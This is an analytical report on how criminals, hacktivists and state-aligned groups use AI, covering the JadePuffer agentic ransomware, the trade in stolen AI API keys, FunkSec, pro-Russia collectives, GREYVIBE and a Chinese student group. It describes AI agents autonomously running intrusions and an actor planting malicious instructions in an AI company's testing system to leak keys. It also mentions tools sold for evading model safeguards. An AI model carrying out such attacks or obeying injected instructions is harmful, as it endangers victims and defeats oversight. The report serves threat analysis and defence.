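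The evidence that an AI was carrying out these steps is strong. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code, full of comments explaining the reason for each action. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and submitted a working 15-line fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person plausibly could.

The AI carried out most of the attack, including the parts that used to require a trained hacker, but people were still involved. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) cites the security company NCC Group, which says that humans chose the target and set up the infrastructure. Someone may also have supplied the password for the database server, since Clark does not know where the agent got it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) therefore overstates the AI's role when it describes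 the operation as "performed entirely by an LLM".

The attack was badly botched as extortion. The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. It also belongs to a working wallet, and Clark cannot tell whether the operator controlled it or the model reproduced it from its training data. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes a colleague at the security company Expel who thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled. An experienced extortionist would have checked that they could receive the payment and restore the files.

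Mascellino (2026) reports in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that JadePuffer returned within three weeks with ransomware built to destroy AI models' files. Both attacks suggest that an agent can let an unskilled operator do serious damage before the operator knows how to profit from it. This greatly increases the harm the operator can do to victims but may not increase the operator's income at all.

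These cases help to test the claim that criminals with modest resources benefit most from AI, which Neves (2026) makes in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network. Neves makes the claim in a single clause, gives no data to support it and does not specify whether "most" is relative or absolute. The article's best example is a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. It also cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, an 89% rise in attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025, but this measures how common such attacks are, not which attackers gained.

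The claim is plausible in relative terms, since the firewall attacker could do little without AI but used it to reach targets in dozens of countries. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates are a better candidate for the largest absolute gain, because they had sales channels and a feared name before they had AI agents. The criminals with most to gain may be those who already know how to sell data and collect ransoms but can't afford programmers.

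### The trade in stolen AI access

One of the first things JadePuffer's agent did was to look for keys to AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Some criminal groups now steal nothing else. They take API keys and the tokens that keep users logged in to AI accounts, and often sell them through brokers to unofficial resellers, who switch to a new key whenever an old one runs out. Anthropic lists three benefits for a thief:

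- **Loot.** Stolen keys and accounts have buyers in established criminal markets.
- **Computing.** The thief can run AI agents for days and leave the bill to the key's owner.
- **Cover.** The AI company's records show the owner's name instead of the attacker's.

The ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner could end up paying for the AI used in those attacks. Frkoo also used stolen access to keep developing the card shop.

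Buyers of cheap access can become victims too. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model, while its software stole the login details for their own Anthropic accounts. The group then sold those details to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the software stayed on the customer's computer, so it could steal new logins even after the victim reset the old ones.

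This trade lets people benefit from hacking they could not have done themselves. A buyer needs only money and can use a leading model anonymously. If the AI company detects the misuse and blocks the key, the buyer can get another. Neves cites Storm-2139, a group that used exposed credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. To make money, it sold the access together with tools for evading the service's safeguards. Its customers, who could have had any motive, also received instructions for making fake sexual images of celebrities.

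It is hard to say how many politically motivated attackers buy from this market. The hacktivist who attacked European parties could find exposed keys without a broker. Computing costs are probably a bigger obstacle for such volunteers than for a gang with ransom income, so cheap keys would help them more in relative terms.

A stolen key doesn't remove the model's safeguards, and the AI company can still spot malicious requests, as Anthropic did in these cases. The owner may also notice the bill and cancel the key. Criminals can increasingly turn instead to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small open-weight models performed competitively at breaking into test systems. A crackdown on stolen keys would matter less to attackers who can run such models.

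At least one criminal, a Russian speaker called GTG-50020, still thought a better model was worth a great deal of effort. The actor had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, in one case taking about 26 GB of data and trying to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it through extortion or sale.

GTG-50020 then targeted the AI industry. The actor planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the company's keys for several providers' models. The actor's software immediately switched to these keys and continued attacking. Over about four days, it tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies, with small changes for each. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty it breached.

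The actor's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Ordinary customers' keys don't give access to unreleased models, which may be why the actor targeted AI companies, some of which test models before release. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed.

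## FunkSec, a ransomware group with hacktivist roots

In December 2024 a new group called FunkSec listed more victims than any other ransomware group. Its members were mostly beginners who seem to have had a lot of help from AI, and they mixed extortion with pro-Palestinian politics. The main investigation, Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (January 2025), counted over 85 claimed victims in little more than a month and found ransom demands as low as $10,000.

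The name FunkSec first appeared on a hacking forum in October 2024, when a member known as Scorpion, or DesertStorm, posted a video of a supposedly leaked call between Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. The recording was clearly AI-generated, so FunkSec's first known use of AI was for publicity, weeks before anyone had seen its ransomware.

The members did little to hide their inexperience. One of them, El_farado, asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. Cyber Daily's *Inside FunkSec, the self-taught hackers supported by AI code* (2025) quotes another of El_farado's posts, from November 2024, asking how to start hacking websites and databases. Another member, Scorpion, posted screenshots that pointed to Algeria and left them up after an associate publicly warned about them. The group still offered a range of products, including its own ransomware for other criminals to use, a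 tool for knocking websites offline and a password generator.

### How strong is the evidence of AI?

Check Point Research relied heavily on the group's English as evidence. The comments in FunkSec's scripts were in perfect English, and its ransomware's source code had similar comments, but its members wrote very basic English everywhere else. This is good evidence that the members did not write the comments themselves, but they could have copied them from other people's code.

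*Inside FunkSec* (2025), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, also describes gaps in the code that would be less likely if someone had copied a finished program. The code contained notes such as "placeholder for actual check", functions that the program never used, and commands for different operating systems that did not fit together.

FunkSec's own statements are less helpful. The group linked its ransomware to AI in several posts, but Check Point Research thinks members probably gave the code to a chatbot and published its reply. SC Media's *FunkSec ransomware chases notoriety with AI-assisted code* similarly describes ChatGPT-written summaries of what the ransomware could do. Those posts show that AI wrote some of the advertising, but not that it wrote the ransomware. The group also released a hacking chatbot, whose suggested questions included "How do you plan a digital heist?"

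The group claimed that AI contributed to only about 20% of its operations, according to *Decrypted* (2025) by Ladislav Zezula, a malware researcher at Gen, which owns the antivirus brand Avast. Sentap, a member of the group, dismissed the idea that AI had "whipped up" the ransomware, according to *FunkSec*, a profile by the Romanian security company Bitdefender. Members had reasons both to exaggerate and to understate AI's role, since using AI made the group sound modern but made its hackers sound less skilled. AI very probably helped to write the tools, but nobody outside the group knows how much of the work it did.

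### Counting victims

Security companies count the victims that ransomware groups name on their leak sites, and journalists and policymakers use these counts as statistics. NCC Group (2025) recorded 574 ransomware attacks in December 2024, the most since it began counting in 2021, and attributed 103 of them to FunkSec. If just ten of FunkSec's claims were false or old, December had fewer attacks than the 565 recorded in November and was not a record month. Computer Weekly nevertheless described all 574 as "confirmed incidents".

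More than ten of the claims may well have been false or old. Check Point Research found that many of FunkSec's leaked datasets came from earlier hacktivist campaigns. Bitdefender found that the group had also claimed many organisations that other ransomware groups had already attacked. Another actor, Babuk 2, then listed some of FunkSec's victims as its own. One theft could therefore appear in the statistics two or three times.

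Real attacks can also differ greatly in seriousness, though a small website and a hospital that has lost all its computers each count as one victim. *Ransomware Under Pressure*, a review by Google's threat intelligence group (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), notes that FunkSec had the busiest leak site from December 2024 to January 2025, but that many of the incidents listed there seemed to be lower-impact thefts of data from websites.

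Researchers disagreed on how many victims FunkSec had claimed, partly because the group edited its own list. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2025) reproduces a notice in which FunkSec said it had "unlisted" most of its past breaches, so the total depends on when someone checked the list and whether they had kept a record.

| Source | Period | Victims claimed by FunkSec |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | First month or so | Over 85 |
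| NCC Group | December 2024 | 103 |
| SOCRadar | To late January 2025 | 129 |
| Zezula | December 2024 to March 2025 | 113 |
| Rapid7 | To mid-2025 | At least 172 |

Leak sites can also undercount victims. Sadayappan and colleagues point out that groups typically name only the victims who refuse to negotiate or pay, so a group whose victims mostly pay might have a short list. If more victims refuse, the lists grow even when the number of attacks stays the same.

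Unreliable victim lists remained a problem after FunkSec. In January 2026 a group called 0APT appeared and listed about 200 victims within a week. GuidePoint Security (2026) described one post as almost certainly invented because the supposed victim had found no ransom note, encrypted files or message from the group. Pro-Russia hacktivists also exaggerate their successes. Anyone who uses such lists to measure how much AI helps attackers will overestimate its benefit to the groups that exaggerate most.

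### A cause, an income and an audience

FunkSec's victims poorly match its stated politics. The group aligned itself with the "Free Palestine" movement and said it was targeting the United States for supporting Israel, but SOCRadar counted victims in 47 countries, with 20 in the United States, 19 in India and no more than six in Israel. Egypt was among the more frequent targets, and there were also victims in Lebanon, Tunisia and Qatar. The group seems to have taken whatever victims it could reach or find.

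FunkSec's political language mainly helped it get noticed and find partners. Bitdefender thinks a shared background in hacktivism helped FunkSec form alliances with other groups, which gave it a bigger reputation and more possible targets. It is unclear how deep that background went. Some people linked to FunkSec had been hacktivists, and an early ransom note named a group called Ghost Algeria. Check Point Research suspects that FunkSec was mostly borrowing the names of defunct groups to gain credibility, but SentinelOne's *FunkLocker Ransomware* reports that some people were active in both FunkSec and the Algerian hacktivist scene, which suggests a closer connection.

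FunkSec's income was probably small. Besides demanding ransoms, the group ran an auction site where stolen databases cost between $100 and $1,000, and sold premium forum membership for $100. At one point it asked $500,000 for the tool to unlock a victim's files, but Bitdefender suspects that the group changed its prices after repeatedly failing to collect ransoms.

In *FunkSec's FunkLocker*, the threat analyst Mauro Eldritch looked up the Bitcoin address in one ransom note and found that only about $3,000 had passed through it. That is less than a third of one $10,000 ransom, although the group may have had other addresses. On the generous assumption that a quarter of the 113 victims on Zezula's list each paid $10,000, FunkSec would have earned about $280,000, less than the average single payment that Coveware recorded in the third quarter of 2025.

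Recognition seems to have mattered to the members at least as much as money. The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware* reports that after Recorded Future News covered the group, FunkSec listed the outlet and one of its reporters on the leak site without claiming to have stolen anything from them. Bitdefender reports that a user called bjorka offered to get a tattoo of the group's logo for $1,000. Scorpion replied that he would rather give the money to Palestine than to a scammer, but later posted a photo of someone with a FunkSec tattoo.

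These motives conflict because recycled data can still get a protest group press coverage, but it makes an extortionist's next threat harder to believe.

Researchers disagree about whether exaggerating their victim counts helps ransomware groups. In CyberScoop's *0APT ransomware group rises swiftly with bluster*, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon says that FunkSec and Babuk 2 began with fake victim lists but had real victims once they attracted *affiliates*, the criminals who carry out attacks with a group's ransomware. Jason Baker of GuidePoint thinks that lying on 0APT's scale drives affiliates away, because a group that lies so openly about its victims might also lie to its partners. 0APT's later history does not settle the question. In April 2026 it leaked internal data from a rival called KryBit, which then took over 0APT's servers and defaced its leak site (Halcyon, 2026).

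### Other hacktivists who turned to ransomware

Other hacktivists had turned to ransomware before FunkSec did. Rapid7 attributes the trend to fading commitment to a cause, the profits from extortion and easier access to tools. Instead of writing their own ransomware, groups could adapt the leaked software for building LockBit's, then rent out the result for a share of each ransom.

In July 2023, GhostSec joined the ransomware group Stormous to attack organisations in Cuba, and the two claimed to have extorted three government ministries. In August they formed a collective called the Five Families with three other groups, and in October GhostSec launched GhostLocker. SentinelOne says FunkSec modelled itself on this community.

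KillSec, a Russia-aligned group active since at least 2021, began by defacing websites and knocking them offline. It added ransomware in October 2023 and started renting it out in June 2024. It offered stolen data at $5,000 to $350,000, far more than FunkSec's auction prices. CyberVolk launched a ransomware service to fund its other operations, but Rapid7 found few groups with this motive.

Hacktivists did not need AI to become extortionists. GhostSec and KillSec made that change about a year before FunkSec appeared, and Rapid7 mentions no AI in its accounts of either group's change. But AI may have let FunkSec make the change with less help. GhostSec worked with an established ransomware group before releasing its own product, whereas FunkSec had its own encryptor, the program that locks a victim's files, within weeks of opening its leak site.

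FunkSec is close to the case of a political group that gets code from a model instead of a criminal partner, but it still looked for partners. In January 2025 it announced an alliance with FSociety, a ransomware group with its own software and an affiliate programme. AI had supplied FunkSec with code, but not with experienced people or access to victims' networks.

### Did AI make FunkSec more capable?

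FunkSec may have reached the top of the December 2024 rankings with little or no help from its AI-assisted encryptor. Its first victims appeared on its leak site on 4 December. An early version of the encryptor's source code reached VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, on 15 December, and the first known working copy followed only on 31 December. Zezula infers that the group began by stealing data and added encryption later. Rapid7 thinks that simple AI-assisted malware explains both FunkSec's fast turn to extortion and its large number of victims, but the dates suggest that this is wrong for at least the first month.

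The encryptor was also poor. Zezula found that samples "mostly fail to work". Pasca (2025), in *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware*, found that one version would not encrypt anything unless it first downloaded a desktop wallpaper. Eldritch found that another version shut down so much of Windows that the victim might have to restart the computer to read the ransom note.

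Kaspersky rated the same software much more favourably, calling its design sophisticated and noting that it combined several functions in one program, which is uncommon. However, Kaspersky researcher Tatyana Shishkova told Red Hot Cyber that AI-generated malware often contains errors, so attackers cannot fully rely on it.

The leaked LockBit software, written by an experienced gang, is a fair baseline for FunkSec's encryptor, and AI may have left the group with a worse one. But a new program was probably harder for antivirus engines to recognise than a copy of LockBit would have been. When FunkSec released version 1.5, only three of VirusTotal's engines detected it.

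Besides an encryptor, a ransomware attack requires breaking into a network, moving through it and avoiding detection. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint, speaking about 0APT, told CyberScoop that these steps can take more skill than writing the encryption program. Nothing published about FunkSec shows that AI helped it much with them, and El_farado's questions suggest that at least one member needed a lot of help.

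AI's contribution to FunkSec's output and visibility is clearer. The group released new versions of its ransomware, sometimes only days apart, and announced each one on its site. The ransomware went from a prototype to "version 2.0" in about two months. Having its own ransomware brand made FunkSec look like a serious gang rather than another group reposting old leaks, and calling the product AI-driven attracted press coverage. SOCRadar described the group's use of AI as more a workaround for its limitations than a true enhancement.

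FunkSec did not last long. Its latest known victim dates from 15 March 2025, more than three months before Kaspersky presented the group as an example of "the future of mass cybercrime". Avast's researchers built a free tool that decrypts the locked files and worked with police to help victims. They released it publicly in July 2025 because they considered the ransomware dead. Europol's cybercrime centre also shared the tool, which is now part of the No More Ransom collection.

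AI may have made the researchers' work easier. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told The Record that malware written with language models has a uniform style and common errors, and that defenders who learn to recognise these can analyse it more easily. Eldritch suspects careless handling of the encryption keys made the decryptor possible. Gen did not answer The Record's question about why the group had stopped.

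## State-aligned hacktivists and freelance operators

FunkSec had to find its own victims, money and partners. Other hybrid attackers get some of these from a government whose aims they serve. These attackers range from crowds of volunteers with little technical skill, through small teams whose relationship to the state is unclear, to professional spies. They can all use much the same AI models, so their other differences are easier to see.

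### Four pro-Russia collectives

In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a warning with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The warning, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), covers four groups that mostly either launch *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, or tamper with the computers that control industrial equipment.

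| Group | Formed | Main activity | Ties to the Russian state, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) | Early 2022 | Denial of service; industrial systems from late 2023 | Military intelligence unit 74455 probably supported its creation and paid for its tools |
| NoName057(16) | March 2022 | Denial of service | An organisation set up on the Kremlin's behalf created it as a covert project |
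| Z-Pentest | September 2024 | Industrial systems | Members came from CARR and NoName057(16) but work separately from military intelligence |
| Sector16 | January 2025 | Industrial systems, especially US energy companies | Members may have received indirect support |

Unit 74455, the hacking team usually known as Sandworm, is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The agencies think most pro-Russia hacktivist groups have no direct ties to the government, though CARR and NoName057(16) may be exceptions.

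On the same day, the US Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian accused of working for both groups. She pleaded not guilty. US agencies differ in how they describe Z-Pentest. The Justice Department treats it as another name for CARR, which it says the GRU founded, funded and directed. CISA and its partners say CARR's administrators grew unhappy with the GRU's support and set up Z-Pentest to work without it. If CISA is right, a group that concentrates on the most dangerous kind of target has left its sponsor.

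### How the groups organise volunteers

Volunteers for NoName057(16) only have to download a program called DDoSia, which uses their computers to help attack targets the group's leaders have chosen. Employees of a Russian state body, the Center for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment, developed the program and paid for the network behind it. According to the Justice Department, the group also published a daily leaderboard and paid its most active volunteers in cryptocurrency.

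The trade publication SecurityWeek attributes over 1,500 attacks to NoName057(16). The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, has recorded 42 incidents involving the group since 2023, all denial-of-service attacks. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland in crypto fueled Great Patriotic Cyber War* that the group launched "Patriotic Online Games" in June 2026, offering cryptocurrency for attacks on European targets. A single volunteer can therefore act out of patriotism, for pay and in the service of a state.

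CARR's attacks on industrial systems took more skill, so its members specialised. The fullest account is the indictment in *United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Central District of California. Prosecutors allege that a handler called Cyber_1ce_Killer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack and paid for rented denial-of-service tools. They link that name to at least one GRU officer. Other members looked for victims, broke into their systems and filmed the results. Dubranova allegedly turned the recordings into publicity, and once promised a finished video within 40 minutes.

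CARR had more than 100 members at times, including minors. One member wrote a manual on attacking industrial systems, and another watched training videos from a fellow member. Members also looked into one another's backgrounds to check their loyalty.

In March 2024 the handler told a CARR leader that his organisation would stop paying for denial-of-service attacks because they did no damage, adding, "If we hit Kyiv with missiles, we won't need DOS." He wanted the group to destroy the enemy's information systems instead. The funding may not have stopped completely, since CISA thinks people from the GRU probably funded CARR's tools until at least September. By October, members were looking into fundraising to pay for the rented service themselves.

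### Real damage and exaggerated claims

CISA and its partners describe all four groups as having limited skills. The groups look for industrial systems that owners have left reachable from the internet with weak passwords or none. Once inside, they change settings without understanding the process those settings control, so they cannot predict the effects. They pick whichever systems are easy to get into and often identify the owner only afterwards, sometimes wrongly.

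According to the indictment, CARR members shut down a Texas public water system in August 2024, causing about 200,000 gallons to overflow. That November, one of them switched off the refrigeration at a meat-packing plant near Los Angeles, which spoiled more than 2,000 pounds of meat and triggered an ammonia leak. The plant had to evacuate for over four hours. The indictment also accuses members of tampering with a Florida car wash and a children's water park in the Netherlands, and of trying but failing to break into an oil and gas facility in Texas.

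Uren (2025) argues in *Dumb and Dumber*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, that these effects are trivial for a country the size of the United States. He notes that all the spilled water would not fill an Olympic swimming pool, and that prosecutors put the damage at the meat plant at "more than $5,000". However, $5,000 is the minimum loss that US law requires for this kind of charge, so prosecutors had no need to prove more, and the plant may have lost far more.

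During an intrusion into a Colorado oil and gas company's systems, one member allegedly told another to change settings so that the "probability of a real accident will be higher". As of December 2025, CISA knew of no injuries from the groups' attacks. Most often, operators temporarily lost their remote view of the equipment and had to run it by hand. Victims sometimes also had to pay specialists to reprogram it.

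The groups regularly claim to have done more than this. Prosecutors say CARR exaggerated to become better known, raise money and recruit. Such claims can be hard to check. In autumn 2026, attackers tampered with commercial freezers in Europe, heating some to 50°C. Okunytė (2026), in *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*, reports that 13,000 systems were still vulnerable in November. NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest took credit, but they may have had no part in the attacks. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, found that they offered no evidence and spoke up only after someone else had suggested they were responsible.

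Attackers with little skill can still be dangerous, partly because they may be less likely than professionals to know which changes to an industrial system could kill someone. InternetUA's *Хакери, пов’язані з Росією, розгорнули кампанію атак на критичну інфраструктуру країн НАТО* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation found attacks on infrastructure in about twenty countries, most of them NATO members. Many of the participants had little technical training, and the article identifies their unpredictability and willingness to experiment with industrial systems as a particular danger.

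### Would AI make the volunteers more dangerous?

There is very little public evidence that the four groups use AI in their attacks. CISA and its partners do not mention it when describing the groups' methods, and none of the 99 acts listed in the CARR indictment involves it. But those acts end in December 2024, when models were much weaker, and a volunteer's questions to a chatbot leave no trace on the victim's equipment.

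Stronger evidence of AI in attacks on industrial systems comes from unidentified attackers. In August 2026 the NSA and four other US agencies warned that someone was using AI-generated scripts to study and prepare attacks on Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. According to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026), the agencies think AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools. The attackers disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring software. Such concealment would be unusual for CARR or Z-Pentest, which film their break-ins and post the videos.

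If the collectives did adopt AI, it would help with some of their limits much more than others:

- **Getting in.** AI would add little per attack, because the groups already get into badly protected systems with free tools. It could help them search for more victims.
- **Denial of service.** These attacks depend mainly on how many computers send traffic. NoName057(16) gets more of those by recruiting and paying volunteers.
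- **Training.** CARR relied on a few members to teach the others. A chatbot could answer a beginner's questions at any hour, in Russian, so the group would depend less on its experts.
- **Understanding the equipment.** This is the limit that matters most. A model could translate an unfamiliar control screen and explain what the equipment does.

A better understanding of the systems a group breaks into could increase harm even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. In a hypothetical case, a group gets into 200 industrial systems a year but does serious damage at only one, because it rarely knows what it is looking at. If AI helped it do serious damage at five, the harm would rise fivefold, whereas using AI to break into twice as many systems would only double it.

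The increase may be smaller than this, for several reasons. A control screen does not show everything about a plant. Staff on site can take over by hand, and many machines have physical safety devices that no remote user can change. Commercial models may also refuse to help. Finally, a group that can get international coverage by hacking a car wash has little reason to study chemical engineering, unless a sponsor insists on real damage, as CARR's handler did.

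Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, is more worried. He told Greig that AI lets people turn a published flaw into a working script they could not have written themselves. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said. His point applies most clearly to breaking in, but the volunteers' larger problem has been knowing what to do afterwards.

### Iran-aligned groups

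Iran also has both volunteer supporters and state fronts. CyberAv3ngers, the supposed hacktivists whom ENISA links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, remained active in 2026. After US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in late February, more than 60 pro-Iranian hacktivist groups mobilised on Telegram within hours, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. NoName057(16) joined them. Researchers at the security company CloudSEK warned that AI now gives anyone knowledge of industrial equipment and its default passwords, while more than 40,000 US industrial systems are exposed to the internet. The warning does not establish how many of the pro-Iranian groups used AI.

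In July 2026, US agencies reported that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers made by several companies. In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian actors. Greig mentions no AI in either case. The agencies did not say who was behind the AI-written Siemens scripts described two weeks later, and similar targets alone are not enough to attribute those scripts to Iranian actors.

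### GREYVIBE

The evidence of AI use is much better for GREYVIBE, a more capable group that the Finnish security company WithSecure (2026) disclosed in May. GREYVIBE had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses, along with some European organisations, since at least August 2025. Its operators speak Russian and keep Moscow working hours. WithSecure is highly confident that their activities match Russia's intelligence interests, but could not establish their relationship to the state. They may belong to a state-backed group, take assignments from one, or work in a mixed team.

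GREYVIBE relied mainly on tricking people into installing spyware. In one long-running campaign, it built websites for fictitious Ukrainian adult clubs. Its operators posed as women on Telegram to win people's trust, then sent them to the sites. Confirmed victims included soldiers, and many victims were in the frontline region around Kharkiv. Later versions of the sites offered a live call that could record the victim's voice and picture. Other lures included fake emails from a Kyiv city official and, probably, sham charities raising money for military drones.

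WithSecure found strong signs that the group used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram AI at nearly every stage. The group used AI to help make the pictures and websites, the scripts that hid malware from security software, and the commands that operators ran on infected computers. It probably also used AI to develop LegionRelay, one of its main spying programs.

LegionRelay had design flaws that exposed part of the system behind it, and WithSecure used them to watch GREYVIBE's activity for an extended period. A human programmer could have made the same mistakes, so AI is not necessarily to blame, but a more experienced team might have noticed them before using the program to spy on an army. WithSecure rates GREYVIBE's skill as low to moderate, partly because of repeated security failures like this.

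The group also got tools from sources other than AI. An early version of PhantomRelay, its other main Windows spying program, appeared in several seemingly unrelated criminal operations. A few infected machines ran cryptocurrency-mining software, which would be unusual for an intelligence service to install. WithSecure has moderate confidence that GREYVIBE has ties to cybercrime, and somewhat less confidence that it includes current or former criminals. Such people would have known where to get malware before chatbots could write it, which raises the baseline for what the group could do without AI.

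The biggest benefit may have been variety. GREYVIBE could produce new lures quickly, and every few months it replaced the scripts that hid its malware. WithSecure points out that researchers often link attacks to a group by finding reused code, so a group that keeps generating new code is harder to track. This especially helps a deniable state-aligned group, since a sponsor gets less political cover from a team everyone can identify.

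### The Changsha group

Anthropic uses the name GTG-10007 for a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One of them had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking.

The group used Claude to search continuously for unknown software flaws. AI agents examined security products and network equipment and tested suspected flaws on copies in a lab, even while the members were away. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and produced working attack code for several families of network equipment. In a single month, one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws.

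Anthropic does not say how many of that dozen were real, and automated searches often produce false alarms. But even one real find could be valuable. AI may have given the group a supply of what even a rich extortion gang like Cl0p has to buy.

Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including US military and government web pages and social media posts. A separate program scored this material and summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions so the agents could resume a campaign where they had left off.

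The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions, but did not break into all of them. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Yet Anthropic also says that the members did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China. Both statements can be true only if AI agents collected the Southeast Asian records largely by themselves.

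It is unclear whom the group was working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the material it collected matched state intelligence priorities, but identifies no sponsor. The students may have been working for an agency or a contractor, collecting flaws to sell, or practising for careers in the industry. The attacks inside China are hard to explain as foreign intelligence work.

These students already had some skill, since one of them was a plausible candidate for a professional hacking job. AI seems to have given them the equivalent of a large staff, which junior specialists lack. GREYVIBE had AI write parts of an otherwise familiar spying operation, while the Changsha group delegated whole lines of work to it. Delegating whole lines of work probably produces more uplift, but it requires people who can design the work and recognise a useful result.

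### A state operation for comparison

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, is an example of how a professional service uses similar AI. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It had more than 20 known target organisations, fewer than the Changsha group's fifty or the 42 that the French-speaking hacktivist attacked alone, so it would look like the weakest of the three if judged by target count.

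Target counts are misleading, as GTG-20006's thefts show. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers, and found details of an unannounced product. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of Ukrainian victims and targeted at least two former high-level officials this way. To reach other people connected to Ukraine, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and combined guest records with data from the guests' own devices.

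The operation also took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

When defenders learned to recognise a spying program, its owners used to need time and skilled staff to replace it. GTG-20006's AI agents took over that work, and people stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. GREYVIBE also changed its tools to stay hidden, but did so over months. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can introduce them.

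Still, the professional service may not have gained most in relative terms. It could presumably have rebuilt its malware without AI, only more slowly, and Anthropic gives no figures for how long that used to take. Anthropic says every type of attacker it investigated has now adopted the agent-based approach it first described in GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign from 2025. The remaining differences between attackers have more to do with factors other than software.

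### What a sponsor supplies

A sponsor's most valuable contribution may be knowing what to steal. A model can list drone manufacturers, but an intelligence service knows which component its army needs to understand and which former official still has influence. It can also use stolen material that criminals can't easily sell. A drone's design might fetch little on a criminal forum, yet it could help an army defeat that drone. Sponsors can also give volunteers material of their own. CARR's handler allegedly sent a member 30 Ukrainians' usernames and passwords to publish.

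Money matters less for the volunteers than it might seem. The GRU allegedly paid for CARR's subscriptions to rented attack services, and CARR hoped to replace that money through fundraising. Cheap or stolen AI access makes small budgets go further. For professionals, the important expense is salaries. GTG-20006's operators could spend days studying a single camera system because they did not need to make money from it.

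A state can offer hackers **protection from arrest**, which AI cannot. According to the CARR indictment, a member told Dubranova in November 2024 that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, had sent Belarusian border officers a paper to help her get from Ukraine to Russia. Independent gangs have no such help, and Spanish and German police were able to dismantle KillSec. But state protection is unreliable. Dubranova was extradited and brought before a US court in 2025, and the United States has offered up to $10 million for information on people associated with NoName057(16).

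Sponsors also impose limits. CARR's handler once told members not to use the rented attack service until he gave the command, and a leader of the group ordered them to spare Serbia and Hungary. A government may want to frighten a rival without causing deaths that could provoke retaliation. Volunteers who leave their sponsor lose its money but are also free of its limits. Z-Pentest's founders apparently did this with no known help from AI, and more groups might be able to if AI could replace the sponsor's tools and training.

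A sponsor increases the harm an attacker can do even without AI, by choosing better targets and putting stolen material to use. The same improvement in speed therefore probably adds more harm for GTG-20006 than for GREYVIBE, even if GREYVIBE depended on AI more. Much of that harm is not financial, since a drone company can keep selling its product after a rival army has copied the plans.

North Korea is unusual because the state itself steals for profit. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. The theft was worth more than seven times Chainalysis's estimate of all ransomware payments in 2025. The thieves had prepared for months and staged fake job interviews, according to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation.

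The thieves also hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool may still have helped the thieves if it did something they could not easily have done another way. Safeguards against customers who misuse a model would do little here, because a legitimate owner was already using the tool.

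## A missile cell in Yemen and groups that mix crime with terrorism

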